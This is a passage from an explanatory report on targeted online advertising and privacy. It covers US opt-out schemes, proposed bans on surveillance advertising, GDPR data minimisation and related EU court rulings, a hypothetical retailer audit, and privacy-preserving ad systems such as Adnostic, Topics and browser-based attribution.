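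The industry also says that people prefer relevant adverts. Meta offers Europeans a version with "less personalised ads", which it says the Commission forced on it. Users of that version dismissed adverts as irrelevant or repetitive nearly nine times as often as users with personalised adverts. Without the starting rate, we can't tell whether such dismissals are common or still rare. People who choose less personalised adverts may also already dislike advertising more than other users do.

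The industry body IAB Europe says people who object to personalised adverts can use its consent standard to withhold consent or withdraw it later. When the Commission consulted on a Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law, IAB Europe (2025) said that five existing EU laws already regulate digital advertising comprehensively. It asked the Commission to apply those laws consistently, give companies guidance before taking action against them, and teach people more about the digital world.

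### Opting out in the United States

Under an opt-out system, companies may track people until they object. American advertising lobbyists argued for this in the 1990s, while privacy advocates wanted companies to ask first. In November 1999, a group of advertising networks announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), whose members would follow a shared code. Its stated aim was to protect privacy while maintaining the value of online advertising. The FTC endorsed the NAI's principles in July 2000 and also recommended that Congress pass a law as a backstop, but Congress did not pass one.

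The NAI's tool uses an *opt-out cookie*. A person visits the NAI's website and selects some or all of its members, and each selected company stores a cookie in the browser to record the refusal. When the browser later requests an advert, the company reads the cookie and must not use that visit for targeting. For precise medical information and real-time location, the code requires members to ask permission first.

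People who clear their cookies to protect their privacy also delete the opt-out cookie that records their refusal. The opt-out covers only one browser, so Anna would have to repeat it on her phone, and it binds only the NAI's members. The NAI had 12 members in 2000, two in 2002 and more than 100 by 2017. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, reported in 2007 that people regularly met errors when they tried to use the opt-out website. The forum's founder later called the NAI's 2013 code "remarkable", so the system did improve. Outside the NAI, some companies offered opt-outs that barely worked. The FTC's first behavioural advertising case, in 2011, was against Chitika, an ad network whose opt-out expired after ten days.

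In December 2010, the FTC had proposed a simpler method called *Do Not Track*. Users would change one browser setting, and the browser would then attach a short signal to every page request to show that they did not want to be tracked. Clearing cookies did not remove the signal, which went to every company that the browser contacted. But no law required anyone to obey it, and a bill that would have told the FTC to write binding rules died in Congress without a vote. Advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups spent years trying to agree on a standard, and argued over what counted as tracking and whether a signal sent by default expressed anybody's choice. Their group closed in 2019 without a standard that the industry would follow, and most websites ignored the signal.

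*Global Privacy Control*, which appeared in 2020, works in almost the same way, but California's regulations require businesses to treat its signal as a legally valid refusal of the sale and sharing of data. Colorado and several other states have similar rules. In 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a Californian case that included an accusation of ignoring the signal. However, a shop that receives the signal from Anna's browser can apply her refusal to her loyalty-card purchases only if it knows that the browser is hers. The tests of Californian opt-outs also found that a refusal does not always reduce tracking.

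The trade publication MediaPost counts about 20 enforceable state privacy laws, and Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island have introduced rights to opt out of targeted advertising since January 2026. MediaPost's *Vermont Passes Opt-Out Privacy Bill* (2026) reports that Vermont's lawmakers have passed a similar bill. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Could Override State Data Privacy Laws* (2026) reports that House Republicans proposed in April to replace the state laws with a national one, which would also let people opt out of targeted advertising. The Democrats' victories in November's elections upended that plan, according to Rijo's *Democrats win Congress* (2026). Americans' opt-out rights will therefore probably continue to depend on where they live.

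### Removing the reason to collect

In *Time to Ban Surveillance-Based Advertising* (2021), the Norwegian Consumer Council, a publicly funded consumer body, argues for banning advertising that targets people through tracking and profiling, which it calls "surveillance-based". The Council argues that consent rules do not reduce the incentive to track people. A company that earns more from fuller profiles will try to get people to click "accept", and will look for another legal ground when consent becomes difficult to obtain. Meta's finding that longer histories keep improving its predictions suggests that this incentive will last.

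The Council does not think better information would help much. It says a person would have to spend hundreds of hours a year reading legal documents to make informed choices, and would still not know which companies held their data. In a YouGov survey for the Council, only one in ten Norwegians was positive about companies collecting personal information online, and one in five found adverts based on it acceptable.

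The law already forbids much of this tracking, in the Council's view, but regulators cannot keep up. Complaints about the largest technology companies pile up in Ireland, where many of those companies have their European headquarters, and each case takes years while the practice continues. Targeted adverts are also hard to inspect, because each one may appear to a handful of people and then vanish. Under a ban, many visitors to a page would see the same advert, and platforms could more easily keep a public register of the adverts they had shown.

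The Council wants the ban to cover Google and Meta's use of data they collect themselves, as well as the trade in data between companies, because even a platform that shares nothing can exploit a person's weaknesses or avoid showing them a job advert. The Council has the same worry about profiles that never leave a person's phone.

The Council compares the proposal to bans on asbestos and ozone-depleting gases, which pushed industry towards safer substitutes. The comparison holds only if targeting does serious harm and the substitute works. The Council concedes that a ban would not end manipulation or disinformation, which also have other causes. Norway's data protection commissioner and the head of Amnesty International Norway joined its call for a ban, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

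American legislators proposed such a ban in January 2022. The Banning Surveillance Advertising Act would have stopped ad networks from using personal data to target adverts, except for a broad location such as a town. It would also have barred advertisers from targeting people by race, gender or religion, or with data bought from brokers. The announcement from Rep. Jan Schakowsky's office, *Schakowsky, Eshoo, Booker Introduce Bill to Ban Surveillance Advertising* (2022), adds that the bill explicitly allowed contextual advertising. The bill defined personal information as anything "reasonably linkable" to a person or device, including browsing records and inferences, according to MediaPost's *New Bill Would Outlaw Most Forms Of Behavioral Targeting*, so a company could not have avoided the ban by replacing names with cookie numbers.

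Senator Ron Wyden, who sponsored a Senate bill of the same name, wanted to remove "the incentive to hoover up users' personal data", according to his office's *Wyden, Booker Introduce Bill to Ban Surveillance Advertising*. Supporters included consumer groups and companies such as DuckDuckGo, a search engine that markets itself on privacy and would have gained from the change. MarTech's *Google and marketing industry predictably hostile to proposed surveillance advertising ban* reports that Google and the marketing industry opposed the 2022 bill. Congress never passed it. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4555* (2026), a bill from May 2026, is far narrower and covers only targeted sports gambling adverts shown to minors.

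In Europe, campaigners had hoped the Digital Fairness Act would go further. The Commission published its proposal in November 2026. *Eine verpasste Chance* (Dachwitz, 2026), a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, called it a missed opportunity. In a 570-page study, the Commission itself had described how existing law fails to control online advertising, yet its proposal leaves most tracking and data trading alone. Dachwitz writes that consumers must keep protecting themselves until a "Digital Advertising Act" arrives.

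In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the civil rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), makes a related complaint about the proposal's rules on addictive design. She objects that companies would mostly have to provide an off switch, which leaves users to find it. The article compares this with cookie banners, where it says companies turned consent into an obstacle course and people's frustration then became an argument for weakening privacy law.

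### Choosing the advert from the page

Campaigners usually propose replacing targeted advertising with contextual advertising. In the older form, a publisher adds a short program to its pages, and the advertising company's software scans them for keywords. An article about English football might then carry adverts for flights to England. Google began selling such adverts on other people's websites in 2003. Keywords are a crude guide, however, and a system that matches the word "flight" may place an airline's advert beside a report of a plane crash.

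A language model can take the whole article into account. It converts the text into an embedding, as Meta does with a person's behaviour. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the system can embed each advert too and pick those closest to the article. It can match a piece about a couple's first home with a mortgage lender's advert even if the word "mortgage" never appears. The company can do this once, when the article is published, and needs no data about the reader.

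The auction can stay much the same, but it now uses the probability that an average reader of the page will respond. Suppose that readers of a touring-bike review respond to the bicycle shop's advert with probability 0.02 and to the insurer's with probability 0.006. At €2 and €5 per conversion, the shop's advert is worth 4 cents and the insurer's 3 cents, so Anna sees the shop's advert without anyone knowing who she is. If she reads about an election instead, the page offers few clues about which advert she would respond to, and a profile would probably predict this better.

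The Council also suggests letting people list their interests in the browser, so that someone who wants adverts for travel or music can ask for them.

Some products sold as contextual still use profiles, and the Council excludes these from its proposal. Contextual adverts can also exploit people's weaknesses. A casino could advertise beside an article about gambling debts without knowing anything about the reader. This risk is one reason the Council wants registers of adverts. Consent banners might not disappear either. Clifford Chance notes that European regulators' guidance appears to require consent even for contextual advertising, because the rules also cover storing or reading information on a person's device.

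### Each side's answer to the other

The industry's most serious objection to a ban is that publishers and small firms would lose income immediately, with only a promise that contextual advertising would replace it. The Council replies that some publishers earned more after they dropped tracking, though it admits that others may not. It also cites a 2020 industry study which found that only half of advertisers' spending reached publishers. If removing intermediaries raised the publisher's share from 50% to 80%, the price of an advert could fall by more than a third before the publisher lost income. An increase that large is an optimistic assumption, since contextual advertising needs intermediaries too.

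Campaigners object that an exchange is fair only if both sides know what they are giving up and are free to refuse. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Call to action against surveillance-based advertising* (2021) says tracking is so widespread that avoiding it is practically impossible. Campaigners can add that the industry resists tools that would make refusal easy, since IAB Europe calls a proposed browser-level consent setting technically unworkable and a severe economic risk. If most people were happy with the exchange, such a setting should cost publishers little.

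IAB Europe answers that a browser setting would stop publishers from explaining what the data pays for. This is reasonable, since someone might refuse tracking in general but accept it from a local newspaper. Clifford Chance cites an IAB Europe study in which many people preferred to consent and pay nothing once they had learned how personalised advertising funds services. The claim that the setting is unworkable is less convincing, because browsers already send a binding refusal in California. A general "yes" would be harder to send, because consent under the GDPR has to be specific.

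Part of the dispute is about values. Someone who regards privacy as a fundamental right may want a ban even if targeting rarely does measurable damage, while someone who puts free choice first may oppose a ban even if such damage is common. But both sides also make claims that evidence can test. Campaigners say that targeting manipulates people and shuts some of them out of opportunities, while the industry says existing law can deal with abuses. They also disagree about whether people can understand and refuse what they are asked to agree to, and about how much money publishers and small firms would lose if companies chose adverts based only on the content of the page.

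## The case for legal limits, data minimisation and privacy by design

Many data protection authorities and lawyers take a position between those of the industry and the campaigners. They would let companies keep targeting adverts, but only with data the companies can show they need, and only for as long as they need it. They would prohibit the use of some kinds of data altogether. Von Grafenstein and Herbort argue that the law must first reduce the risks of personalised advertising to a level society can accept, and that consent forms can work only after that. They would ban the use of data about vulnerable groups. They do not call for a general ban because it could be patronising to people who find relevant adverts useful.

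Under an opt-out system, people have to find each company that uses their data and opt out. A legal limit on how much data companies can use protects people whether or not they click anything, and still leaves a business such as a bicycle shop some way to find likely customers. How well the limit works depends on whether anyone can determine how much data a campaign needs.

### Cavoukian's seven principles

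Privacy by design is older than the GDPR. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, writes in *Privacy by Design* that she developed the concept in the 1990s. She argues that obeying regulations is not enough to secure privacy, and that protecting it has to become an organisation's normal way of working. The table lists her seven principles, as given by Standards University, and its right-hand column adds an application to advertising.

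| Principle | Applied to an advertising system |
|---|---|
| Proactive, not reactive | The company looks for privacy risks before launch, without waiting for complaints |
| Privacy as the default setting | Tracking stays off until the viewer turns it on |
| Privacy embedded into design | The auction runs without sending the viewer's identifier to every bidder |
| Full functionality | Engineers look for a design that both sells adverts and protects the viewer |
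| End-to-end security | The company protects each record from collection to deletion |
| Visibility and transparency | Outsiders can check what the system collects |
| Respect for user privacy | Viewers can easily find and use the privacy settings |

The second principle reverses the American opt-out model. The fourth, which Cavoukian calls "positive-sum", is the hardest to accept for advertising, because finer predictions raise a platform's revenue in some auctions. A platform that discards data may therefore earn less, and no design can guarantee that it won't.

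### What Articles 5 and 25 demand

Unlike Cavoukian's principles, the GDPR is legally binding. Article 5 sets rules for every use of personal data, and three of them bear directly on advertising. *Purpose limitation* means a company must state a specific purpose when it collects data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible one. *Data minimisation* means the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for that purpose. *Storage limitation* means the company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.

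Article 25 requires companies to design their systems to follow these rules. Its first paragraph, on protection by design, requires a company to build in measures that put the rules into effect, both when planning the system and when running it. The second, on protection by default, allows the system to process only the data necessary for each specific purpose unless the user changes something. This limit applies to how much data the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it stores them and who can see them.

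The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, explains these duties in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes such guidelines as formally non-binding but highly persuasive in practice. A company must be able to demonstrate that its measures work. It may consider cost when choosing between measures, but cost does not excuse non-compliance. The duties also apply to systems built before the GDPR, and a company may not use an old system for personal data if it cannot make that system compliant.

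Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company minimising data first asks whether it needs personal data at all, then whether less detailed or aggregated data would do. Once it no longer needs to identify anyone, it must delete or anonymise the data it holds. In one example, a transport company wants statistics on passengers' routes. It does not store ticket numbers, because they would link one passenger's trips together. Where a single route could still identify someone in a thinly populated area, the company cuts off the beginning and end of the route.

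Another example is a business that holds names, addresses and purchase histories to deliver goods and take payment. It considers buying software that would combine everything it knows about each customer and estimate their purchasing power, to target adverts better. Advertising was not part of the original purpose, so the business must check whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one and has a legal ground. If not, it must leave those functions unused.

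For the systems described earlier, this means that a bid request should not carry a street address if the town would do. A platform that keeps a history of 5,000 actions per person has to justify that length and delete old entries automatically. An app developer who installs an advertising company's code must switch off any function that lacks a legal ground.

### Case C-252/21: which legal grounds can support personalised adverts

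Besides following Article 5, a company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. Three could plausibly support personalised adverts: a contract with the user, the company's legitimate interests, and the user's consent. The EU's Court of Justice examined all three in case C-252/21, which it decided in July 2023 (CJEU, 2023).

The case began as a competition dispute. SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find* (2023) explains that Facebook's users had to accept terms that let Meta collect data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites and link it to their Facebook accounts. In February 2019, Germany's Federal Cartel Office decided, based on breaches of the GDPR, that this was an abuse of Meta's dominant position. Meta challenged the decision, and a German court referred the questions of EU law to the CJEU.

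The contract ground covers data that a company needs to do what it has promised, such as the address a shop needs to deliver a parcel. The CJEU held that the processing must be "objectively indispensable" to the contract, with no workable and less intrusive alternative. Being useful or mentioned in the terms is not enough. Personalised content may be useful to Facebook's users, but Meta could offer them the social network without it. The judges therefore doubted that the contract required it, and left the final check to the German court.

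Legitimate interest has three conditions. The company must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the data to do so, and the user's rights must not outweigh that interest. Personalised advertising can meet the first, since the GDPR's preamble accepts that direct marketing may be a legitimate interest. Meta failed on the third because, the Court held, even when a social network is free, its users cannot reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised adverts without their consent. The Court added that Meta processed potentially unlimited data and monitored much, if not almost all, of what users did online.

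Fieldfisher, a law firm, attributes this result to the scale and impact of the processing as well as to users' expectations. If scale was decisive, a shop that targets adverts with very little data might still rely on legitimate interest. The Court named scale as one factor to weigh, but it ruled against Meta on users' expectations before assessing how extensive Meta's processing was. A social network would therefore take a considerable risk by assuming that scale was decisive. Under its European policy, OpenAI takes the more cautious approach of asking for consent to personalised adverts.

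That leaves consent. The Court held that users can validly consent even to a dominant company, but that dominance counts as evidence against a free choice and Meta must prove the consent valid. Users must be able to stay on the service while refusing uses of their data that the contract does not require. Meta must offer those who refuse an equivalent version without that processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Companies now cite that phrase to defend consent-or-pay offers. Users must also be able to agree to the use of their Facebook activity while refusing the use of data from other websites.

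The ruling also widened the protection of sensitive data, which companies may not process unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A visit to a website can count as sensitive data if it reveals, for example, an illness or a sexual orientation. This applies even if the company did not want to learn this, and even if the inference is wrong. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

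### Case C-446/21: why a company may not use everything for ever

Consent to personalised adverts does not settle how much data a company may use for them. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems raised this question in an Austrian case against Meta. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law, Meta used pixels and similar tools to record visits to third-party sites, including those of political parties and sites for gay readers. Schrems then received adverts for an Austrian politician and adverts aimed at gay people. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that he had posted nothing about his sexual orientation or political views on his Facebook profile. *CJEU*, published by noyb, the organisation Schrems founded, describes Meta's position as treating all personal data as one big "data pool" for advertising.

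The Court started from the order in which the GDPR's rules apply. According to Taylor Wessing, processing must first comply with the principles in Article 5, then have a legal ground, and finally respect the person's rights, such as access and deletion. A user's valid consent therefore supplies the legal ground, but the company must still comply with the data minimisation principle.

The judges also reasoned that the longer a company stores data, the more serious the effect on the person's private life, so the company must keep the data no longer than the purpose requires. The national court decides how long is justified in a particular case, but the Court itself ruled out unlimited storage for targeted advertising as a disproportionate interference with users' rights.

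In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU held that data minimisation does not allow a platform to use everything it obtains about a person to target adverts without a time limit and without regard to the kind of data. A company may not collect personal data generally and indiscriminately, and must leave out whatever is not strictly necessary for its advertising. The court cited the GDPR's Article 25 rule on default settings in support of this restriction on collection.

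Meta could also point to a public panel discussion in 2019 at which Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation. The GDPR's prohibition does not cover sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The Court accepted that the remark might fall under this exception, but the exception would not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation from websites and apps.

Austria's Supreme Court applied the ruling in December 2025. noyb, which represents the winning side, reports in *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025) that Meta must stop showing Schrems personalised adverts without valid consent, and must keep sensitive data apart from other data unless an exception applies. Meta cannot avoid this duty by saying that it does not collect sensitive data on purpose or cannot technically distinguish it from other data. Meta replied, in a report carried by bbc.bm, that the case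 concerns old practices, that it no longer uses sensitive data to personalise adverts, and that it disputes the findings on outside data. The court said that it had judged the situation as of 2020.

The rulings are hard to apply to a system like Meta's, which condenses thousands of a user's past actions into a single row of numbers. Engineers cannot remove the health information from that row afterwards. They would have to filter the history before the model processes it, which means deciding in advance which actions reveal something sensitive.

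### Two bans in the Digital Services Act

The GDPR lets companies use sensitive data if a person explicitly consents. Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online services, bans *online platforms* from showing adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, even to people who have consented. Online platforms are services, such as social networks and marketplaces, that publish what their users post. Article 28(2) bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling when they know with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. Both rules have applied to platforms generally since February 2024.

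A platform can still show a 15-year-old an advert for football boots beside a football video, because matching the advert to the video requires no profile. Small platforms are exempt, and a news site that publishes only its own articles is not a platform, so its adverts fall under the GDPR alone. The ban on profiling minors also depends on what the platform knows about a user's age. The Act does not oblige platforms to collect extra data to determine users' ages, which avoids one privacy problem but gives them some reason not to check closely.

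It is unclear whether either ban applies when a model steers adverts to people with diabetes but nobody chose that category. In C-252/21, the Court counted data as sensitive if the processing reveals a protected fact, whatever the company intended. If courts read the Digital Services Act the same way, Article 26(3) would cover many such predictions, but if they require a deliberate choice, it would mainly cover audiences that an advertiser selected by hand.

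### An audit of a shoe campaign

A hypothetical retailer with twelve shops, a website and an app wants to advertise running shoes. It holds its customers' precise locations, purchases, hashed email addresses and two years of browsing on its website. An auditor first asks it to write down the purpose. "Personalised marketing" would be too broad to test anything against, so the retailer settles on "selling this spring's running shoes in April, online and in our twelve shops".

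The app records each phone's position every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The campaign uses these records only to decide whether the advert names the nearest of the retailer's twelve shops or none. The phone can work this out itself and send only the result, or the customer can type in a postcode. Because the retailer doesn't need the coordinates, it should stop collecting them for this purpose and delete those it has.

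The retailer believes older visits to its website help predict sales, so the auditor asks for evidence. Of last April's buyers, 950 had looked at running shoes there in the previous two years.

| Last look at running shoes before buying | Buyers | Share found with a history this long |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 900 | 94.7% |
| 31 to 90 days | 40 | 98.9% |
| 91 days to two years | 10 | 100% |

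The oldest 21 months of records help the retailer find only about one buyer in a hundred, which is a weak case for keeping them. The choice between a 30-day and a 90-day limit is less clear, because it requires a judgement about how much privacy 40 sales are worth. With either limit, the retailer can replace the list of pages and times with a category and the week of the last visit.

The browsing records have another problem. The retailer also sells shoes for people with diabetes, and a visit to those pages can reveal an illness. Under the ruling in C-252/21, it would not matter that some visitors were shopping for a parent. If the entries in a browsing record can't be separated, one such visit could bring the whole record under the rules for sensitive data. The website should leave those pages out of its advertising records from the start.

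**Purchases.** The retailer needs its order records for deliveries, returns and tax, and may have to keep some of them for years. The EDPB's customer-database example shows that this does not entitle the marketing department to use them. Purchase data would help the campaign mainly by preventing it from advertising running shoes to someone who has just bought a pair. If this new use passes the compatibility check, the campaign needs only a record that the customer has bought running shoes, expiring after six months, and not the price, the size or anything else in the order.

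The retailer wants to upload 40,000 hashed customer email addresses so that a platform can build a lookalike audience. Chambers confirms that pseudonymised data remain personal data, so the GDPR still covers the hashed addresses. The retailer could instead advertise beside articles about running, which is coarser targeting but doesn't use the customer list. It could try each method in a different group of similar towns and compare total sales. If the results are close, the upload is hard to justify. If the retailer goes ahead with the upload, it should include only customers who have agreed, use the list only for this campaign and have the platform delete it after matching.

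The retailer must in any event keep one list of the addresses of people who have objected to direct marketing. People have an absolute right to object, and a company that deletes every trace of an objector may write to that person again the next time it obtains the address.

The audit also has to cover Meta's pixel on the retailer's website. Deleting the retailer's own records sooner achieves little if the pixel sends each page view to Meta, which keeps data much longer. The retailer can restrict what the pixel sends, but it cannot audit Meta's servers.

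### Are the principles too vague to build from?

Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz (2011) object in *Engineering Privacy by Design* that the principles leave engineers with little idea of what to build. A programmer told to embed privacy into the design still doesn't know which data to leave out. Ira Rubinstein and Nathaniel Good (2013) make a similar complaint in *Privacy by Design: A Counterfactual Analysis of Google and Facebook Privacy Incidents*, which reviews ten incidents, including Beacon, a Facebook advertising programme that showed people's friends what they had bought on other websites. They concluded that established engineering and usability methods could have prevented these incidents, but that regulators who called for privacy by design had not translated it into such methods.

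The legal texts are open to the same criticism. The EDPB acknowledges that Article 25 requires no specific measure, and calls its own lists of design elements "neither exhaustive nor binding". PANELFIT's *Guidelines by the European Data Protection Board* says that PANELFIT's guidance covers the process of applying the duty, while the EDPB's text does not. However, McAuley, Koene and Chen (2020), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 4/2019*, praised the draft guidelines' level of detail and examples, though they also asked for changes.

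Some of this openness is justified, because a law that had named hashing as an approved safeguard would now endorse a method that barely protects phone numbers. Article 25 refers instead to the "state of the art", so a measure that was adequate when a company installed it can later become inadequate.

Others have tried to supply the missing method. Cavoukian and the computer scientist Dawn Jutla set up a committee at the standards body OASIS in October 2012 to write privacy documentation standards for software engineers, according to Standards University. Gürses and her co-authors propose starting from data minimisation. One of their examples is a road toll that depends on where and when people drive. The obvious design sends the toll company a record of every journey. In their alternative, a box in the car calculates the fee and sends only the total, with a cryptographic proof that lets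 the company check for cheating.

In *Privacy Design Strategies* (2014), Jaap-Henk Hoepman turns the legal principles into eight instructions for the early stages of design. Four concern the data: minimise, hide, separate and aggregate. The other four concern how the organisation deals with people and regulators: inform, control, enforce and demonstrate. Each can be carried out with known techniques. For the shoe retailer, "separate" means keeping orders and advertising in different databases, "aggregate" means storing the nearest shop instead of coordinates, and "demonstrate" means keeping a log to prove that the deletions happened.

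These replies answer much of the objection, but they do not supply quantities. An engineer with Hoepman's list and a narrow purpose can make a lot of progress, as in the audit. But the instruction to "aggregate" does not specify whether the retailer should group its customers by postcode or by region, and neither the GDPR nor the EDPB gives a number. heise online's *ECJ* makes the same point about storage, for which the GDPR sets general principles but no fixed period.

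### When the purpose makes everything necessary

One objection to data minimisation is that it restrains only companies with modest aims, because each company defines the purpose its data must serve. If that purpose is "showing each person the most relevant advert", almost any fact about the person will help a little. Meta could then use its finding that longer histories keep improving its predictions as a legal argument for keeping those histories.

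The EDPB answers that a company must define its purposes specifically, before it designs the processing. Von Grafenstein and Herbort would take part of that choice away from companies by having the law define five sub-purposes: retargeting people who left a purchase unfinished, adverts based on individual profiles, adverts for groups of similar people, contextual adverts, and measuring results. Each would have safeguards suited to its risks. A company that only wanted to remind Anna of the shoes in her basket could not use that purpose to justify processing two years of her browsing history. The proposal does less to limit data use for profile-based adverts, because companies still benefit from knowing more about each person.

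C-446/21 gives a stronger answer, because the Court accepted targeted advertising as Meta's aim and still held that it could not justify unlimited data. Necessity in EU law therefore includes a test of proportionality, and a small gain in accuracy does not automatically outweigh a large intrusion. The ruling defeats the claim that a broad purpose makes all data necessary, but it leaves room for a company to keep nearly everything for, say, five years, exclude a few sensitive categories and argue that it has distinguished data by time and type. A regulator would have to show that less data would be enough, or at least find the company's own justification inadequate. Experiments on models trained with less data would be useful evidence.

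According to noyb, the Austrian case lasted 11 years and cost more than €200,000, for damages of €500. Von Grafenstein and Herbort think that the GDPR is flexible enough in principle, but that legal uncertainty, the industry's complexity, companies' lack of knowledge or willingness, and weak enforcement have kept it from working. They therefore say that if companies and regulators cannot manage the coordination that strict limits require, lawmakers may have to ban personalised advertising after all.

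## The case for redesigning ad systems to need less data

A retailer that limits its own records still has to trust Meta with whatever the pixel sends. Many privacy engineers and some browser makers want to remove the need for that trust. They argue that the law tries to control what companies do with profiles they already hold, but engineers could build advertising systems in which no company holds a profile. The viewer's phone or browser would keep the record of what she has read and bought. Advertisers could still reach likely customers and find out which adverts led to sales.

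An ad system has to choose relevant adverts and count the sales that follow, and both jobs now rely heavily on tracking. Engineers have developed ways to do each with less data. Google built several of these into its Chrome browser, but announced in October 2025 that it would retire most of them.

### Adnostic: the browser picks the advert

Toubiana, Narayanan and colleagues (2010) argued in *Adnostic* that behavioural advertising and privacy need not conflict. They built a Firefox extension that creates a profile of the user's interests on the user's own computer. It takes keywords from each page's title, description and address and matches them to about 600 interest categories borrowed from Google's advertising settings. Pages count for more if the user visits them often or stays on them longer. To learn which words belong to which category, the team collected 1.25 million bookmarks that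 people had labelled on a bookmarking website. The resulting table takes up less than a megabyte.

When Anna opens a news page, the ad network sends her browser about 20 adverts instead of one, each labelled with a topic. The network picks them using the page's content and the advertisers' bids, without using her profile. An extension in her browser then displays the advert closest to her interests. It downloads all 20 because requesting only one would reveal which advert it had picked.

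Billing is harder when advertisers pay for each impression, because the network must charge the right firm without learning which advert appeared. Suppose it sends three adverts, from an insurer, the bicycle shop and a hotel, and Anna's browser shows the shop's. The browser records this as (0, 1, 0), encrypts each number separately and returns all three. The encryption is *additively homomorphic*, so anyone can add the encrypted numbers, or multiply them by a known price, without decrypting them. If an impression costs 2 cents, the network multiplies each number by 2 and adds it to that advertiser's encrypted running total. The shop's total rises by 2 cents and the others stay the same, but the network cannot tell which one has changed. At the end of the month, a trusted outside company decrypts the totals.

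A malicious browser might send (0, 50, 0) to run up the shop's bill. Each reply therefore includes a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows the network that the list contains exactly one 1 and the rest zeros, without revealing where the 1 is. With 30 adverts, the proofs add about 9 kilobytes.

The network still learns which adverts people click. Toubiana and colleagues left clicks visible because networks need them to detect fraud, and because advertisers see them anyway and would probably pass them on. A dishonest advertiser could exploit this by labelling an advert "wrist watches" and writing "click here to get five dollars" on it. The browser would show the advert to people interested in watches, so anyone who clicked would reveal that interest. The researchers suggest that networks filter out such adverts and that the browser occasionally shows an unrelated one, which would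 make a click weaker evidence of a person's interests.

The team tested whether Adnostic could sort pages into categories, but not whether the adverts it chose sold as much as those chosen by a tracking system. A selection of twenty adverts was reasonable when networks divided people into 25 to 100 groups, but it is a poor substitute for Meta's ranking system, which starts with tens of millions of adverts and a history of thousands of actions. Adnostic also cannot stop a network from tracking people by other means, though the team expected contracts to forbid this. They proposed that networks offer Adnostic alongside their existing tracking service, for instance to people who had opted out or to sites such as Alcoholics Anonymous that did not want to expose their visitors.

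### Topics: a few broad interests

With Topics, the advertising company still chooses the advert, but Chrome gives it only a rough description of the viewer's interests. Google's *Topics API for Web* sets out the steps:

1. Over a week, Chrome notes which of the sites Anna visits contain code that uses Topics.
2. A model on her device assigns topics to each site from its name alone. A site called dogs.example would get "Dogs", whatever the article she read there was about.
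3. Chrome ranks the week's topics and keeps the top five.
4. When an advertising company asks for her interests, Chrome returns at most three topics, one for each of the last three weeks. It picks each at random from that week's five.
5. With a probability of 5%, Chrome instead picks the topic at random from the full list, so a company cannot be certain that any answer is true.

A company can receive a topic only if its code was present on a site with that topic during those weeks. A firm with code on gardening sites but not tennis sites could therefore learn of Anna's interest in gardening but not in tennis. Google excluded subjects such as ethnicity and sexual orientation from the list, and users could delete individual topics or switch the feature off.

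Three broad interests reveal much less than a list of pages. But the selection served advertisers too, because Chrome ranked subjects that the industry had rated "high utility" above others, even if Anna visited sites about those more often. The answers also accumulate from week to week, and several research teams have used them to re-identify people.

### Protected Audience: an auction inside the browser

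Topics is too coarse to show Anna an advert for the shoes she left in a basket. Google designed a second system, Protected Audience, for this kind of advertising, which the trade calls *retargeting*. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

When Anna looks at running shoes, the shop asks her browser to add her to an *interest group*, such as "looked at running shoes", and the browser stores the membership on her device. When she later opens a news site, the browser holds an auction among its stored groups. On her device, each advertiser's code makes a bid, and code from the seller of the ad space scores the bids. If the shoe shop bids 4 cents and a hotel she looked at last week bids 3, the browser fetches the shop's advert. The design is meant to let the shop reach her without learning that she reads this newspaper, and without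 the newspaper learning about her shopping.

Real-time bidding sends data about the viewer to every bidder, whereas in this design the bidding code runs in the browser, where the data is. The weak point is what comes out of the browser afterwards, such as the advert and the reports on who won. Google created the *fenced frame*, a sealed part of the page that stops an advert and the surrounding site from exchanging data, but Grib and colleagues found none in use in six months of weekly measurements. Other researchers have found ways to leak information or build stable identifiers through the auctions.

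### Counting sales without following buyers

Advertisers also want to know whether their adverts worked. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, is developing a common way for browsers to measure this. Its *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a working draft from September edited by engineers from Google, Mozilla and Meta, explains how the method would count conversions.

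When Anna sees the meal-kit company's advert on a news site, the site has her browser save the impression on her device. The browser doesn't share this record with anyone. If she signs up for meal kits two weeks later, the company's site requests a report from the browser. The browser searches its saved impressions, selects one to credit, and writes the result as a short row of numbers, with one position for each version of the advert. A sign-up credited to the version with children becomes (1, 0). If Anna never saw either version, the browser writes (0, 0). It then encrypts the row, so the company receives a valid report either way and can't tell the two cases apart.

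The company collects many such reports and sends them to an *aggregation service*, which returns only the totals. Two independent organisations run the service. The browser splits each number into two random-looking shares, one for each organisation, so neither can read an individual report. The following invented example counts sign-ups credited to the advert with children. All sums keep only the last two digits.

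| | Anna (1) | Ben (0) | Clara (1) | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation A receives | 37 | 82 | 15 | 34 |
| Organisation B receives | 64 | 18 | 86 | 68 |

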